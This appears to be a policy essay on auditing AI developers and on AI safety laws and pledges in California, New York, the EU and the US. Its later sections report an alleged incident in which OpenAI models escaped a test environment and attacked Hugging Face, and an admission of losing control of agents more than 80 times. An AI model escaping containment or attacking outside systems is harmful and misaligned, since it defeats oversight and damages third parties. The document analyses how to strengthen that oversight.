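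Former insiders know where to look, so a ban on hiring them would deprive evaluators of some of their best staff. It would be useful to know how many people move each way between developers and evaluators, and how soon after an evaluation, but Bak-Coleman only gives examples.

Friendships are even harder to regulate. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many of these ties would disqualify an accountant. METR deserves credit for disclosing the ties, since few readers would otherwise have known about them.

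### The case for working on the developer's terms

Evaluators can reply that, for now, they can mostly get access only with the developer's permission. If METR had insisted on a court's powers in 2025, it would have learned nothing about how Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4. Evaluators with ties to a developer have also published unwelcome findings, as METR did about Anthropic's warning threshold and Epoch AI did about o3.

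Evaluators can also check the redactions. METR (2025) read both the full and public versions of Anthropic's first sabotage report and found the redactions justified on balance. METR (2026) judged the redactions in the report on Claude Opus 4.6 against four stated criteria.

This is a good argument for accepting the access, but the critical findings are weaker evidence of honesty than they seem. Gujarat's auditors also reported violations under the old system, but they put about 15% of readings over the limit when the true figure was about 44%. Their critical reports alone could have made them look quite independent. To find out how much evaluators leave out or soften, someone has to repeat a random sample of their work, and nobody has done this for AI.

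AI evaluators may do better than Gujarat's auditors, who competed on price to write reports that the regulator hardly used. METR, for example, publishes under its own name, and many readers would notice a whitewash. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can work better in a market with few auditors, but add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough without a regulator.

### What Gujarat supports

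Brundage told Kahn that insurers, investors and large customers might start to demand audits. That would lead to more audits, but Gujarat's old system already made audits compulsory, and they were close to worthless. Who picks the auditor would matter more. An insurer that hires its own auditor has a reason to want an accurate report, because it has to pay out if a flattering one turns out to be wrong. If the insurer only asks the AI company for a certificate, the company can look for an auditor who will give it a favourable one.

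Anthropic says it would prefer pooled funding, which corresponds to one of Gujarat's four changes. The evidence supports pooled funding as part of a package in which someone other than the developer also assigns the evaluator and checks the evaluator's work. If developers paid into a common fund but each chose its own evaluator from a list, evaluators would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

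Assigning auditors would be harder in AI. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and not all of them could examine a whole AI company. A new evaluator also needs time to learn how a company works. METR noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's staff survey only on a return visit. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where such knowledge is hard to acquire. An AI evaluator could serve for several years, as long as the developer can't end the assignment early.

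Repeat checks are the part AI companies and evaluators could copy soonest, at least for some claims. A second team could recheck a random fifth of the test logs that an evaluator had approved. But Gujarat's colleges used the same standard instruments and procedures as the auditors, and nothing comparable exists for the largest AI risks. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. If two evaluators disagree about that, nobody can tell which one deserves the bonus, and paying them to agree would reward whoever guesses the other's opinion.

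The experiment didn't test rules about share ownership, job offers or redactions. Such rules are probably worth having, because random assignment doesn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company. The experiment also provides little evidence about who should decide what an audit covers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than the public. Its example is a 2021 New York City law requiring audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, a problem that even a completely honest auditor would not have fixed.

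Gujarat's reformers also had a regulator that could cut off a factory's electricity. Without such a regulator, the auditors might still have told the truth, but the worst polluters would have had much less reason to act on the audits.

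## What do laws and pledges require to be checked?

The main laws on advanced AI, in California, New York and the European Union, mostly require developers to publish safety documents, not to lie in them, and to send some further material to a regulator. Unlike the court order that covered Gujarat's factories, these laws don't require developers to hire auditors. The clearest promise to bring in an outside auditor is in a two-page agreement that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, but the agreement has no enforcement mechanism.

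### Four duties

A law can require a company to publish, to publish truthfully, to give a regulator access, or to submit to an outside audit. A company can meet one of these duties and fail another, for example by showing a regulator accurate records while misleading the public. The table shows the requirements as of December 2026.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act, as amended | EU: AI Act and Code of Practice | White House Accord |
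|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same companies | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations; the Code covers those who sign it | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX |
| From when | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025; fines from August 2, 2026 | Signed September 29, 2026; first deadlines December 31 |
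| Publish | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Similar to California | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk | A roadmap for safety controls |
| Publish truthfully | No materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Penalties for false statements | Fines for misleading answers to the regulator | Nothing specific |
| Regulator access | Summaries of risks from internal use; incidents within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Documents and the model itself, on request | None |
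| Outside audit | No | No | Outside tests of the model, with exceptions | Yes, but voluntary |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

(Operations are the calculations a computer performs in training, a rough measure of how large a model is.)

The EU's maximum penalty is much larger than California's. The EU can fine a company with a turnover of €20 billion up to €600 million, or 3% of its turnover. California's maximum for a single violation is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that has to publish a framework, and a smaller share for larger companies, though a company could commit several violations.

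### California holds companies to their own rules

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first American law on the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It followed a stricter bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. According to Steptoe, another law firm, early proposals in 2025 would have required third-party audits, but the final law left them out. A large developer only has to say how far it used outside evaluators, and it can lawfully say that it used none.

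The company also writes the safety framework itself. The law sets the topics, such as how the company tests for catastrophic risks and protects its model weights, but leaves most of the content to the company. The company must then follow its framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The justification needn't list every promise the company dropped, and the rate of silent revisions Zhu found suggests that many would go unmentioned.

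The duty to follow the framework could still make audits compulsory indirectly. A developer that writes "an outside auditor will examine our safety controls every year" into its framework has to arrange the audit or publicly change the promise. California could therefore enforce a pledge that the White House can't, but only if the company chooses to put it in the framework.

According to the law firm ZwillGen, a system card can serve as the report that the law requires with each new model. Companies may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the unredacted text for five years. A later investigator can then compare what a company published with what it knew at the time.

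The ban on false statements covers only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. Anthropic's mistake about the puzzles it used to train Claude Opus 4.5 would probably fall outside the ban. An analysis for the California State Assembly lists further limits that legislators added while considering the bill. They exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections.

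Under the same amendments, the public documents no longer include risk assessments of models that companies use only internally. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential. The companies write the summaries themselves, so the state receives another curated account unless it asks for the evidence.

### New York's faster reports and Europe's stronger powers

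New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and the amendments brought most of it into line with California's SB 53. The main differences are New York's higher penalty for repeat violations, its new oversight office within the Department of Financial Services, and its shorter deadline for reporting incidents. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, which compared the two bills in 2025, gave the deadlines for reporting serious incidents as 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. A short deadline gives a company less time to settle on a version of events, but the first report will also contain more mistakes.

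The European Union gives its regulator much more power to investigate directly. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model. If these aren't enough, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. The Commission can fine a company that refuses access or gives misleading answers.

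The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined, but companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply with the act. Signatories send their safety frameworks, every update to them, and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, but the public may get only a summary.

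The Code expects signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model's systemic risks before it goes on the European market, with two exceptions. A company can skip outside evaluation of a particular risk if it can show that the model is at least as safe in that respect as one that has already been through the process. It can also skip it if it started looking for evaluators early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. In that case, it has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

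Both exceptions are reasonable, because repeating a full evaluation for a slightly cheaper version of an old model adds little and qualified evaluators are scarce. But the company is the first to judge whether its model is "similarly safe" and whether the evaluators who applied were qualified. The AI Office can challenge these judgments, so how narrow the exceptions are will depend on its enforcement.

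Even without the exceptions, this is an evaluation of the model rather than an audit of the company, so it wouldn't confirm that the developer ran every test it reported.

### The first complaints

In February 2026, within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking the law. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a high cybersecurity risk. In such cases, its framework called for special safeguards against models that deceive people or sabotage research, and the Midas Project saw no sign of them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk came "in conjunction with" an ability to work alone for long periods, but admitted that its wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026).

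OpenAI wrote the disputed sentence itself. A law that holds companies to what they write gives them a reason to write vaguely, and a company that had promised nothing about sabotage could not have faced this complaint. The attorney general's office told Fortune only that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws.

The Midas Project's next allegation was about missing information. In May 2026 OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, written to meet the new law. The framework says that OpenAI will assess each new model for four kinds of risk (cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control) and assign each risk a tier from one to three. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported that the system cards for three later releases, including GPT-6 Astra, contained no tiers. OpenAI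 had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which has no category for loss of control.

OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied, and that the newer document explains how its existing practices fit the regulations. The system cards don't show whether OpenAI skipped the loss-of-control assessment or carried it out and didn't publish the tier. Skipping it would be far more serious, and only someone with the company's records could find out.

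On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July incident in which its models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, while breaking its internal policies. It also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of trouble for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. Almost all of these allegations are about process, and none has yet been proven in court.

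The title page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. The state can use these broader laws against any misleading business statement, without having to show that it concerned a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 describes. Florida took a similar route in June with a suit that, according to the Florida Attorney General, alleges that OpenAI and Sam Altman disregarded warnings from experts inside and outside the company. PPC Land reports that the suit relies on laws against deceptive practices and misrepresentation, with penalties of up to $10,000 per violation. For now, a developer that publishes a misleading safety document may face more legal risk from consumer law than from the laws written for AI.

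The Californian case also suggests that compelling access can take a lot of work. Bonta's office had subpoenaed OpenAI, and says it received public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. Yet according to the complaint, OpenAI also admitted to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Without knowing what counts as losing control, nobody can tell how alarming that figure is, and it could include many trivial cases. But readers of a system card need totals like this and can't work them out themselves.

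*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up profits from the risky ones. OpenAI's spokesman said that the suit singled out the company for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports and would keep working with the attorney general.

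Plaintiffs in a San Francisco class action over the same incident cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI can't excuse itself by saying the agents acted alone, according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also describes a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI had ignored staff concerns about cybersecurity months before the attack. The state says it was still trying to get emails of this kind.

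### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy the most advanced models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises them:

- The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, and makes sure they don't break into other systems.
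- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

The last layer could give directors a source of information besides the executives they supervise, something OpenAI's board had lacked. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*).

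The accord originally had no deadlines, but on December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House announced some. By December 31, 2026, each of the six companies is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for its safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have in place minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee by the same day, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

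Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, whatever the contract covers. The published dates also include no date for releasing a report to the public.

The deadlines are also in an odd order. The companies are to hire auditors a month before they need to have the standards the auditors will presumably apply, and they will write those standards themselves. In January, before the standards are due, they might ask an auditor to help draft them, and the auditor would later be judging its own work.

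Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this conflict in general terms. The accord doesn't define who may carry out an assessment, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties before the work begins, and independent review of the assessors. Desai's firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms, which is a reason to be careful with the proposed remedy. But anyone who reads the accord's two pages can see the gaps.

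### The bills in Congress

The accord says it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. But Trump opposes federal legislation, and none of the proposals in Congress has passed. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares the three main ones. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in who would do the checking and what the consequences would be.

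The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would make developers embed outside evaluators in their development process, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, September 2026). OpenAI backs the bill. The revised version that Transformer describes sets no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators might find a fault but have no rule to judge it against. The SAFE AI Act, so far only a discussion draft, would place the government's own evaluators inside the companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people, which would give developers a financial reason to want accurate reports. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

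Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Anthropic had been circulating its own draft bill, which Politico published on October 16. Under that draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would need no licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said that wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

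Whether a company needs approval or the government needs a court order matters for verification because it determines who is hurt by missing evidence. If a company needs approval, a gap in its test records may delay its launch, so it has a strong reason to fill the gap, but if the government has to prove imminent danger, the same gap helps the company. The drawback of approval is that a slow or timid regulator could hold up a safe and useful model for months.

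### Should audits be compulsory?

The main argument for mandatory audits is that a company with embarrassing records can decline a voluntary audit, choose a narrow one or end the arrangement. Competitors that are more open are then at a disadvantage. Voluntary audits are therefore least likely at the companies where auditors would find the most problems.

Cost is a weak objection to auditing the largest developers. For a company with revenue just above California's $500 million threshold, an audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four levels would cost about 0.1% of revenue. Delay could cost much more, since the company might have to hold back a finished model while auditors work. The objection is stronger for small developers, and Desai accepts that an expensive process could shut them out. A law could address this as SB 53 does, by placing most duties only on large companies.

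It is harder to say who would do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a plan for compulsory testing before release by CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards. The plan assumes that a private industry of assessors, which does not yet exist, will develop. The institute suggests that with only about five leading laboratories, government assessors might be faster and more independent. They would have no client to please, but the government would need enough of them. If five laboratories each released a major model every two months, and each model got the ten business days that METR had with Claude Opus 5.5, assessors would need 300 business days of testing a year. That is more than one team can do, and ten days allows only a fairly shallow look at each model.

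Under the plan, a developer could release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. This rule would keep understaffing at the agency from stopping every launch, but it also means a company loses nothing if the testers are overworked. The institute concludes that the requirement would be only as effective as the agency's capacity allowed. If a legislature made audits compulsory without funding auditors, very few real audits would take place.

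Security is a serious concern, although auditors can reduce the risk by working on the company's own computers. Trump has also said that models are so complex that it is "very hard" for an outsider to examine them. But METR's clearest corrections at Anthropic were about what the company had done, not how its models work. The Hugging Face attack also showed that leaving a company's testing unexamined creates security risks too, which may fall on other organisations.

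The most troubling objection to compulsory audits is that they might reassure people without making anything safer. Brundage and colleagues support audits but worry that they could become a "checkbox exercise". Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology used the same phrase to Rubio-Licht. She said outside testers can find faults but can't change how a company behaves without other measures, such as agreed ways of measuring risk, channels for reporting failed checks and a duty to fix what the testers find.

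Legislators could limit this danger by restricting what an audit report may imply. They could require the auditor to publish which systems it examined, what the company refused to show, and how much deception it assumed the company was capable of. "We checked 20 of 200 test logs and found no errors" is less comforting than a certificate of safety, but much harder to misunderstand.
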